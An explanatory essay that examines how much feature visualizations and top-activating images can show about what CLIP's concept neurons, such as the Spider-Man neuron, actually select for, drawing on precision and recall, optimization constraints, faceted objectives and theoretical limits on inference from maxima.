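# How reliable are feature visualizations and top-activating images as evidence of what CLIP neurons select for?

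## CLIP's concept neurons and the evidence offered for them

Researchers use feature visualizations and top-activating images to infer what a single neuron in an image-recognition network responds to. A feature visualization is a synthetic image whose pixels a program has adjusted step by step to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible. The top-activating images, or top exemplars, are the pictures in an existing dataset that give the neuron its highest values. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) relied largely on such pictures to report that single neurons in CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, respond to particular people, places and ideas. How well that finding is supported depends largely on what pictures of a neuron's strongest responses can establish.

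### CLIP and its neurons

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers. They trained the encoders together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each training step pushed the numbers for a picture closer to those for its own caption and further from those for every other caption in the batch. CLIP has no fixed list of categories, so to sort pictures with it, a user writes the category names as short texts, and CLIP picks the text that best fits each picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, although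 CLIP had used none of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained.

Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in all the versions of CLIP they examined, but they concentrated on the mid-sized RN50x4, whose image encoder is a ResNet that uses about four times the computation of a ResNet-50. They studied the encoder's last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons.

A neuron, or unit, is one channel of a network layer or, in a transformer, one coordinate of a layer's output. It produces a number for each image, called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when this number is high. The scale of activations is arbitrary, so Goh and colleagues express them in standard deviations from zero. Most images produce activations close to zero, and the number of images falls roughly exponentially as activation increases. Strong activations are therefore far rarer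 than weak ones, but more common than a bell curve would predict.

When Goh and colleagues write that a CLIP neuron responds to text, they mean text visible in the image, such as a word on a sign or a word drawn by a program. The text encoder is not involved. They set aside agreement between the image and text encoders as uninteresting, because CLIP is trained to produce it. The surprising finding was that the image encoder had learned to read a little, and that some of its neurons activated strongly for both a thing and its written name.

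### The 2021 claim

The best-known example is neuron 244 of RN50x4, the "Spider-Man" neuron. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, to comics and drawings of the character, to spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". Two members of the team, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh, first noticed it while looking through top exemplars. For contrast, the article shows a neuron from InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but responds little to drawings of faces or to text.

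Goh and colleagues call neurons like neuron 244 multimodal and sort them into families. Some respond to a region of the world, others to an emotion, a religion, a holiday, a brand or a style of drawing. A yellow neuron fires for the colour and for images of the words "banana" and "lemon". Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model.

Goh and colleagues limit their claim in several ways. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognize through combinations of neurons, not a dedicated neuron for each. In announcing the work, OpenAI added that CLIP often recognizes that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but that the team searched for a San Francisco neuron and found none. Neurons that do respond to a particular person or concept also fire, more weakly, for associated things. For example, a Barack Obama neuron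 fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the neurons to the topics that language models learn from words that occur together. They note that neuroscientists have used the term "concept neurons" for similar cells in the brain, but warn that it might lead people to overinterpret the artificial ones.

### The comparison with the human brain

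The article opens by discussing *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The researchers worked with eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains to find the source of their seizures. In a first session, they showed a patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed several views of the subjects that had made any cell respond. One unit in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. It did not respond to pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman.

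Few of the recorded units were such cells. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject, and eight responded both to an individual and to the name. Later recordings have found more. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports that 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the written name for its content, and it reserves the term "concept cell" for those 86.

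Human neurons also resemble CLIP's in their weaker responses. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another human neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her name, written or spoken, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg.

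The evidence for CLIP's neurons differs in kind from the evidence for the human ones, however, and this matters more than the likeness between the neurons. Quian Quiroga and colleagues fixed their set of pictures before each test and recorded every response and every failure to respond, so they could count hits and false alarms. The Halle Berry unit scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 means that a cell responds no more to her than to anything else, and 1 means that it separates her pictures perfectly from the rest. But each set contained only about 89 pictures on average. They wrote that they could explore only a tiny part of the possible stimuli, and that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each cell may stand for more than one class of images. Researchers can run millions of images through CLIP, but a page of top exemplars shows only the images that activated a neuron most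 strongly, so the page for neuron 244 leaves out any Spider-Man pictures that failed to activate it.

### What the researchers looked at, and the survey of fifty neurons

For their overview of the layer, Goh and colleagues looked at three things for each neuron: feature visualizations, top exemplars, and the English words that most activated the neuron when rendered as images. They labelled the neurons in their gallery after looking at hundreds of stimuli that activated each one. For a few neurons, including the Trump neuron, they also labelled images by hand across the whole range of activations. In addition, they made CLIP misclassify objects by adding written words to the picture. For most neurons, the only evidence offered is the visualizations, exemplars and words.

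To estimate how common understandable neurons are, "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer. It classes 38 of them (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%) as interpretable, nine (18%) as polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and three (6%) as not yet interpretable. A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated concepts, and a facet is one of several distinct kinds of image that excite the same neuron, such as faces or written words.

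The interval is what the usual formula gives for a random sample of 50. It accounts for sampling variation, since another 50 neurons might have given a somewhat different share, but not for uncertainty in the judging. Goh and colleagues judged the neurons themselves, published no rule for telling the three classes apart, and reported neither independent judges nor any measure of agreement between judges. "Interpretable" presumably meant that a member of the team could find one description that fit a neuron's pictures and words. If so, the survey measures how often the strongest stimuli share a recognizable theme, which is a weaker finding than 76% of the neurons responding to their theme and little else.

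Goh and colleagues' estimate of how many neurons are regional, in the same article, shows how much such a figure can depend on the definition. In RN50x4, 64 neurons (2.5%) had geographic words as all five of their most exciting words. Many others responded to words associated with a region, such as "hockey" for a Canada neuron. Counting these conservatively gave about 4%, and they write that a more liberal definition might give as much as 8%.

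Later work on language models suggests the same. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) describes two attempts by Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the CLIP article, to interpret the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of them. In 2026, with newer AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. The network was the same both times, but the standards had changed, at least in part. This makes it hard to treat a share of "interpretable" neurons as a property of the network alone, and it means the two figures are not a straightforward measure of progress.

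### Polysemantic neurons

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Zoom In* as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the possibility that the neuron detects some feature shared by cats and cars, because its feature visualization showed a cat's eyes and whiskers as well as the shiny front of a car.

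CLIP also has polysemantic neurons, and Goh and colleagues noticed that the concepts such a neuron responds to often have a superficial link. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" and suggest that the concepts overlap in one facet, here the spelling, and then spread out in separate directions, though they do not rule out coincidence.

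In October 2026 Cammarata returned to neuron 4e:55 in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, he says he opened the grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times, asked himself what single thing they might have in common, and saw almost at once that it was a V shape. The neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata now argues that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees. He objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata has since softened the example. He writes in a revision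 of 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

The disagreement over the V shape matters for the evidence about CLIP, because experienced researchers looked at the same grid of images six years apart and drew opposite conclusions. The images narrowed down what excites the neuron but did not settle whether that is one concept or two. The same doubt applies to the Spider-Man neuron, because someone had to decide that a spider, a comic-book hero and a printed word belong together. Most people would agree with that grouping but would not group an actor with a velociraptor, and other cases will fall in between.

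### Three meanings of "selective"

A neuron is selective for a concept if it responds to that concept and not to others. This can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

The first is high precision. Precision is the share of strongly activating images that show the concept. If a neuron fires strongly for 100 images and 95 of them show Spider-Man, its precision is 95%.

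Recall is the share of all images of the concept that activate the neuron strongly. A neuron might fire only for Spider-Man and still miss most pictures of him. Precision and recall both depend on the threshold for a strong activation. Lowering the threshold can only raise recall, but it usually lowers precision. Papers also use these terms differently. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), "recall" refers to a score based only on highly activating inputs, which is close to what most work on selectivity calls precision.

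The third meaning concerns what causes the neuron to fire. A neuron may have high precision for one thing because it detects another thing that tends to accompany it. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from InceptionV1. Many of the images that most excite one neuron show clocks, so an observer could easily take it for a clock detector, but the paper's experiments indicate that it responds to curves of a certain orientation. The paper separates the claim that curves cause the firing from the claim of "purity", which is that the neuron has no second, unrelated function.

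Top exemplars are mainly evidence of precision, and only at the neuron's highest activations. Neither they nor feature visualizations measure recall. Visualizations are evidence of cause. Olah and colleagues argue that they establish a causal link, since the optimization put everything in the picture there to make the neuron fire more. They consider exemplars and visualizations together "already quite a strong argument". The combination is strong evidence that a certain pattern is enough to excite the neuron, but much weaker evidence that nothing else does. Cammarata and colleagues concede that a neuron could respond weakly to a second class of images that its visualization does not show. Multimodal neurons have one advantage here, because a photograph of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider" share so few lines or colours that a simple visual pattern can scarcely explain both responses.

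### A worked example

Suppose, for example, a dataset holds 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 show lighthouses. Neuron A activates strongly for 200 images, and 190 of these show a lighthouse. Its precision is 95% (190 of 200), and its recall is 19% (190 of 1,000). Another 20,000 images fall in the mid-range, where the activation is clearly different from the neuron's usual level but well below its maximum. Only 400 of them (2%) show a lighthouse.

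Neuron B, also hypothetical, has the same 200 top-activating images. Its mid-range is much smaller, with 1,000 images, 810 of which show lighthouses.

| Activation | Neuron A: images | Neuron A: with a lighthouse | Neuron B: images | Neuron B: with a lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 190 (95%) | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| Mid-range | 20,000 | 400 (2%) | 1,000 | 810 (81%) |
| Lower | 979,800 | 410 (0.04%) | 998,800 | 0 |

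If the activation threshold is lowered to include the mid-range, neuron B detects every lighthouse in the dataset, and 83% of the images above the threshold show one. Neuron A then detects 59% of the lighthouses, with a precision of about 3%. Its mid-range activations still carry some information, because lighthouses are twenty times as common there as in the dataset as a whole. But inferring a lighthouse from a mid-range activation of neuron A would be wrong 98% of the time.

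A researcher who looks at the twenty strongest images for each neuron sees the same set both times, with around nineteen lighthouses in it. That set would be the same whether the 19,600 other images in neuron A's mid-range all showed factory chimneys, which would suggest that the neuron detects tall thin structures, or had nothing in common. Feature visualizations would not distinguish the two neurons either, if the same pattern drives both to their highest values.

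Real neurons can look like neuron A. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same object, so this unit qualifies. However, the dataset contained 1,241 monarch images, so the top 60 included only 5% of them. When Gale and colleagues lowered the activation threshold to the level that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it did not show monarchs.

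That last figure is partly due to the rarity of monarchs. They make up fewer than two in a thousand of the pictures, so even if the unit responds to only a modest share of the others, those will far outnumber the monarchs. Gale and colleagues also accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a question of terminology. But rarity does not explain the misses. Activations for the monarch pictures were spread across the unit's entire range, and 72 of them were exactly zero.

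## How the visualizations are made and chosen

Feature visualization is the evidence that bears on what causes a neuron to fire. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe a neuron in InceptionV1 (which they call GoogLeNet) whose top-activating images show baseballs, though it may respond only to their stripes. Goh and colleagues built on their method. How much the CLIP visualizations reveal about causes depends on what besides the neuron shapes them.

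### From noise to a picture

The program starts with random noise and runs it through the network, whose weights stay fixed. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the neuron's activation would change if each number describing the image rose slightly. It moves all the numbers a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps per picture. For most pictures they maximized a channel's activation over the whole image rather than at one position, so the same motif can appear in several places.

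On its own, this procedure produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the neuron but that people cannot interpret. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand why, but they trace part of the problem to layers that skip or pool positions, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They had to constrain the search to get a legible picture.

One constraint is that the program describes the image as a sum of waves instead of adjusting pixels directly. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry the fine detail. The program scales the waves to have equal energy. Since low frequencies dominate in photographs, a step of a given size then changes broad shapes far more than fine detail. Red, green and blue also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the program works with combinations of them that vary independently.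 The resulting pictures have smoother shapes and less grain. Neither change rules out any image, but both affect the route the optimization takes and perhaps which of many possible images it reaches.

The other constraint is that, before each step, the program randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to five degrees and shifts it again by up to eight pixels. Larger patterns still activate the neuron after these changes, but a speckle that works only in one exact position does not, so the process favours solid, object-like forms.

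Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the disturbances in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They made visualizations for the output units of FlexiViT, a transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures. The units' output reached 3.22 with the disturbances and 12.4 without them, but the pictures made without them were less like real photographs on both of the measures used. The legible picture is therefore the best that the program found under constraints that researchers adopted for legibility, and other pictures excite the unit more.

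Suppose a program maximizes s(x) − λR(x), where s(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, R(x) is a penalty for unwanted properties and λ is the weight of the penalty. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty acts as an assumption about what images look like, so the picture reflects both that assumption and the neuron's response. For example, if the penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, a smooth surface in the picture is poor evidence that the neuron responds to smoothness.

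The constraints also don't guarantee a typical image. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimized images for a model that predicts brain activity from the activations of the vision network V-JEPA 2. Their images drove the predicted response of the brain's face area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. A recognizable image can still be far outside the range of a network's normal inputs, so the network may not process it the way it processes a photograph.

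### Why one picture is not enough

According to Goh and colleagues, when a neuron has several facets, ordinary feature visualization often either draws them on top of one another, which makes nonsense, or shows only one. They suspect the outcome depends on whether the facets inhibit each other.

For example, suppose a neuron responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, and that signs of one suppress the response to the other. The initial noise will happen to contain slightly more of one, say the left-facing head. Strengthening that head then raises the activation, while strengthening the other lowers it, so the picture ends up with a single head facing left. Without the suppression, strengthening either head raises the activation, and the program draws both in the same space. A reader could not work out the neuron's full range from either picture.

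Earlier researchers had tried to make several pictures for one neuron. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, grouped training images into clusters and made a visualization for each cluster, including ten for a bell pepper output unit. They picked their published examples from the inner layers by hand. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimized several pictures at once, with an extra term that favours differences between them. For one InceptionV1 neuron, this corrected a mistaken impression. The ordinary visualization suggested the top of a dog's head, including the eyes, but some of the varied pictures had no eyes and suggested fur texture. The neuron's top exemplars fitted the texture reading, and they included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

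Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that the extra term, which pushes the pictures to differ, can also make unrelated things such as eyes appear in them. This matters for CLIP because the faceted method also adds a term to the objective.

### The faceted objective

Goh and colleagues steer each picture toward a theme chosen in advance, such as faces or text. They collect images of the theme and train a linear probe to distinguish them from generic natural images. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation in a lower part of the network by a weight and adds up the results. The program then looks for the image that maximizes

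f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here x is the image. The function g is the lower part of the network, which turns the image into a list of activations, g(x). The function f is the part above it, which computes the studied neuron's activation from that list. Ordinary feature visualization maximizes f(g(x)). The gradient ∇f(g(x)) lists the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with each lower-layer activation. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The list w holds the probe's weights, which are positive for activations typical of the theme and negative for those typical of other images, and wᵀ means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results.

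A simpler objective would add wᵀg(x), the probe's ordinary score for the image. Goh and colleagues found that their version gives far better pictures, and they believe this is because the gradient acts as a filter. If the neuron ignores some lower-layer activation, the gradient there is close to zero, so increasing that activation adds almost nothing to the objective, however typical of the theme it is.

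Suppose the lower layer has only three activations, for eyes, upturned mouths and printed letters, and the face probe gives them weights of 2, 2 and −1. If an image produces activations of 3, 3 and 1, the simple score is 6 + 6 − 1 = 11, with eyes and mouth contributing equally. Suppose also that a happiness neuron's gradient is 0 for eyes, 0.5 for mouths and 0.4 for letters. Multiplying each contribution by its gradient gives a filtered term of 0 + 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. Eyes no longer contribute, so the theme term pushes the picture toward a smile.

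For the face theme, Goh and colleagues used a mixture of FairFace, a face collection balanced by race, gender and age, and Flickr-Faces-HQ. For the pose theme, they used marked regions of pictures in VOC2012, a collection for testing object recognition. For the architecture, indoor and nature themes, they used SUN397, a database of scenes. They list no images for text or logos. The probe learns whatever separates the chosen images from generic photographs, so if the face images are mostly close-ups, it will also score close-ups higher.

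### What the theme term builds in

The second term is meant to make the picture look like the theme, so a face in a neuron's face facet is not by itself evidence that the neuron prefers faces to other things, or even that it fires for ordinary photographs of faces.

The filter weakens this objection but does not remove it. If the lower-layer activations typical of faces reduce the neuron's activation, their gradient is negative and the theme term penalizes them. A well-formed face suggests that at least some of those activations excite the neuron. But this condition is easy to meet. A neuron for peaches might meet it by responding to rounded outlines and warm colours that faces also have. The gradient also changes with the image, so the program can raise the theme term by finding an unusual image at which the neuron happens to be sensitive to parts of faces. The formula also has no separate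 coefficient to balance its two terms, so the theme's influence depends on the size of the probe's weights.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of how much an added score can change a visualization. They generated images to excite a feature of the image model DINOv3, which they found using a second network trained to break the model's activations into simpler parts. They also rewarded the images for matching a fixed text prompt, as judged by CLIP. Across four images, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the prompt score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the content of the images changed markedly. Very different pictures can therefore produce nearly the same activation, and the added score can then determine which of them appears. This is only one example, and its added score had no gradient filter, so it may overstate the effect in the faceted method.

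In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) adjust an image until CLIP's output for the whole image matches a description. To keep the description from appearing in the image as writing, they subtract a score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", with a weight of 0.3 or 0.6. Whether letters appear in the image therefore depends partly on that choice.

The expression or identity of the face in a face facet is better evidence of what a neuron selects for than the presence of a face, because the face probe is the same for every neuron. Goh and colleagues' face facets for emotion neurons include smiling, crying and wide-eyed shock. These differences can't come from the probe, so they must come from the neurons or from the random starting noise. Repeated runs from different noise would show which. But a reader who already knows that a neuron is labeled "crying" will easily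 find tears in its facet. It would be more convincing if people who had not seen the labels could match the faces to the neurons.

Running the same facet on random directions would test whether the face comes from the facet rather than the neuron. A random direction is an arbitrary weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, so nobody has reason to associate it with a concept. If most random directions also produced well-formed faces, the face in a neuron's facet would be almost no evidence about that neuron. If they produced clear expressions as often as neurons do, the expressions would not be evidence that single neurons are special either. Another useful comparison would be to run the facet on neurons that don't respond to photographs of faces.

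No one appears to have published this control for the faceted method, but there are related ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert visualized random directions in InceptionV1 without a theme and found that they often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons did. They chose the printed examples for being interpretable and gave no rates. Goh and colleagues had the same impression of CLIP. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) shows optimized images for randomly sampled neurons and includes a vision transformer with random weights, to check that the patterns come from training. The faceted control should be feasible, since OpenAI's *clip-featurevis* (2021) is public code for some of the diagrams in the CLIP article.

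### Which pictures were published

The main figure in Goh and colleagues' article shows neurons from four CLIP models, which the team sorted by hand into families. Each neuron has a short label and one picture. According to the caption, people chose the labels, and the picture is an ordinary or a faceted visualization, whichever best illustrated the neuron, so the pictures and labels match partly because someone selected them to match.

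The size of this effect depends on how many pictures were available. The article mentions seven themes: text, logos, faces, pose, architecture, indoor scenes and nature. If all seven were available for every neuron, there were eight candidates, counting the ordinary visualization. Suppose each uninformative picture has an independent one-in-five chance of seeming to fit a given label. With eight such pictures, the probability that at least one seems to fit is 83%.

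Goh and colleagues are open about the selection. They link each neuron to Microscope, an OpenAI website with further visualizations and top exemplars, so readers can see more than the chosen picture. They also mark another display as cherry-picked. For each of several emotion neurons, they searched for the captions that CLIP matched most strongly to the neuron, and printed a selection from a set of 28. Choosing the clearest picture is reasonable in a guide to thousands of neurons, but it makes the figure poor evidence of how often visualizations are clear. The sample of 50 neurons is more useful for that question, although it lacked independent judges.

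The quality of feature visualizations also depends on the model. Goh and colleagues had difficulty getting the technique to work on the largest CLIP models and could not explain why. Work by Fel and colleagues suggests a possible reason. When they applied the 2017 method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the pictures had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do, which did not happen with the older networks LeNet and VGG. They suspect that boosting the low frequencies stops working in very deep networks. It is unclear whether this also explains the trouble with CLIP. In 2025 Fort and Whitaker still found that some CLIP models gave particularly bad images, for no obvious reason. Evidence from feature visualization is therefore weak or missing for the largest models, though a failed visualization does not mean that a model lacks concept neurons.

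### The cat and car argument

Goh and colleagues defend visualizations with the argument *Zoom In* had already made about InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, whose visualization shows a cat's whiskers as well as parts of a car. They reject the idea that the neuron responds to both because a cat's eyes might look like headlights.

This is a good argument against the headlight explanation. If only paired bright spots mattered, whiskers would add nothing to the activation, and the program probably would not draw them. The argument is weaker against shared cues in general, because the program works through all the layers below the neuron. Some of those layers may contain detectors for parts of cats, and 4e:55 may rely partly on them for information about a shape that cats and cars share. The program would then draw a cat to excite those detectors. In that case, the whiskers would show that cat detectors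 feed the neuron, but not that the neuron represents cats and cars as two unrelated things. Cammarata's V shape could be such a cue.

The 2017 visualizations of this neuron that show cats, foxes and cars raise a smaller doubt, because they used the term that rewards variety, which can produce stray eyes. The term is unlikely to produce a whole car by accident, but eyes alone would be weak evidence of what the neuron selects for.

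A better test would vary the shape and the object separately. Researchers could show the network V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car, and cats' heads altered to remove the V. If the neuron responded to the plain shapes but not to the altered heads, the V shape would explain most of its behaviour. If it still responded strongly to the altered heads, it would be responding to cats themselves and not only to the V. Cammarata reports a response to V-shaped flames, which covers only the first half of this test.

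The argument is harder to apply to CLIP's faceted pictures. In a face facet, the probe pushes the image toward eyes, mouths and skin, so these details no longer show that the neuron itself responds to faces. The method pushes toward a face picture and a text picture for any neuron, so getting both doesn't prove that the neuron responds to both. For text, Goh and colleagues' measurements of activations on images of English words are more direct evidence.

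Even when a visualization separates two things a neuron responds to, it cannot show whether they belong together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, acknowledges that the line between a faceted neuron (one that responds to knives, forks and spoons) and a polysemantic one (dice and poetry) is subjective, because nobody has defined what it means for things to share a meaning.

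### Newer methods

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to make visualizations look more natural. Fel and colleagues fix the strength of each frequency at its average in real photographs and let the program change only the phase, which determines where the waves line up. This leaves only two random disturbances, cropping and noise. Another classifier, VGG16, recognized 64% of their pictures of FlexiViT's classes, compared with 30% of those made with the 2017 method. They acknowledge that a picture may need to look unnatural to reveal a misleading cue that a network relies on.

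*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates a picture whose lower-layer activations resemble those of real reference images, instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. The pictures are much easier to recognize. CLIP assigned 67% of those made for ResNet-50's classes to the right class, compared with 7% for the 2017 method. For a neuron in an inner layer, however, the reference images are the image patches that activate it most. The method gives more weight to activations that matter to the neuron, which should remove some incidental background. Even so, the picture is partly a summary of those patches, and if they all show baseballs, it may well show one too. It therefore cannot serve as an independent check on them.

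Other methods rely on image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for text prompts whose generated images activate a classifier's neurons. Zhou and colleagues use the activation of a DINOv3 feature to steer a generator directly. The images are realistic, but it can be hard to tell which details come from the generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favoring natural images could hide unnatural patterns the model responds to.

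The recent work closest to CLIP is *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026), which studies DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 is the same general type of model as CLIP. The researchers examine features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. They strengthen or weaken one feature and turn the altered activations back into an image to show what changes.

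To test the pictures, researchers asked the language model GPT-5.6-Terra which of two new images would activate a feature more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For SigLIP 2 features and photographs of birds, the model was right 61.0% of the time with top exemplars alone and 63.8% with the edited pictures added. Adding ordinary photographs with low activations instead of the edited pictures helped more, raising the score to 67.9%, and using all three kinds of image gave the highest score, 69.2%.

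These results concern features spread across many neurons. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites a 2022 visualization study in which Ghiasi and colleagues found some CLIP features that responded to themes such as death or music across images with no visual similarity. Görgün and colleagues list CLIP-based transformers as future work. No one seems to have applied the 2025 and 2026 methods to the neurons that Goh and colleagues labelled.

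## What theory says a maximum reveals about a neuron

Even if a program could find the exact image that excites a neuron most, with no distortion from constraints, themes or selection, a user would still have to infer the neuron's response to all other images from that one. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without strong further knowledge about the neuron, the image guarantees almost nothing about those other responses.

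### Prediction as a test of understanding

Geirhos and colleagues treat a neuron as a function f that takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation scaled to the same range. They model a visualization as four items: the input where f is lowest, the input where it is highest, and the values f_min and f_max at those two inputs. This model favors the method, because real programs find a good image, not necessarily the best one, and the main figure in the CLIP article shows only what excites each neuron.

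They model understanding as prediction. A user applies some rule to the four items to predict f(x) for a new image x. The rule can be a formula, another network or a person's judgement. The user might want to predict the exact value, a value within some margin of error, or only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The last goal is modest, since anyone who understands what a neuron detects should be able to tell whether a new image will excite it.

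A user who always guesses the midpoint between f_min and f_max needs no picture and is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2, because f(x) always lies within that range (Proposition 1).

Theorem 1 shows that, for several broad classes of function, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For any rule and any function f in such a class, the class also contains a function f′ that has the same visualization but for which the rule is wrong at some input by at least half the range. The user cannot tell from the visualization which of the two functions produced it.

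Theorem 2 gives the matching result for the easier question. For any rule and any non-constant f, there is an f′ with the same visualization for which the rule places some input on the wrong side of the midpoint.

### Two units with the same extremes

A simple example is an image with a single pixel, whose brightness x runs from 0 to 1. Unit P's activation rises slowly from 0 to 0.05 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then climbs steeply to 1. Unit Q's activation climbs steeply to 0.95 by x = 0.1, then rises slowly to 1. Each activation curve consists of two straight lines.

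| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P | 0 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Unit Q | 0 | 0.950 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, with the same values there, so their visualizations are identical. At x = 0.5, however, their true values are 0.944 apart. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.472 for both units, and any other guess is wrong by more for one of them. Moving the bends closer to the ends brings this 0.472 error arbitrarily close to 0.5.

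The easier question can't be answered reliably either. At 0.5, P is near its minimum and Q is near its maximum, so each possible answer is wrong for one of them. The same is true of every x between about 0.05 and 0.95.

The width of that stretch matters because the theorems measure error at the single worst input, and a rule that failed on only one odd image would still be useful. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that their results also hold for other measures of error, with different constants. That cannot be true for every class of functions, since a narrow spike in a function can make a prediction very wrong at one point while hardly changing the average error. In this example, though, the average error is also large, because P and Q differ by 0.85 on average over the interval. Any prediction therefore has an average error of at least 0.425 for one of them.

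### What further knowledge would help

Geirhos and colleagues examine ten classes of function, each representing something a user might know about a unit before looking at its visualization. One class is affine functions, which are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user reliably predict its value? | Can the user reliably tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
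|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to the optimum on some data | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No | No |
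| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The two rows on networks follow from the interval example, because a large enough network can reproduce P or Q exactly. The row on trained networks is not specifically about networks trained on photographs. "Trained" there means only that the network is the best possible predictor for some distribution of data, and one can invent such a distribution for any function. For example, P is optimal if x is drawn uniformly from the interval and labeled 1 with probability P(x).

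A convex curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so assuming convexity rules out Q but not P. This reduces the error that no rule can avoid from half the range to a quarter.

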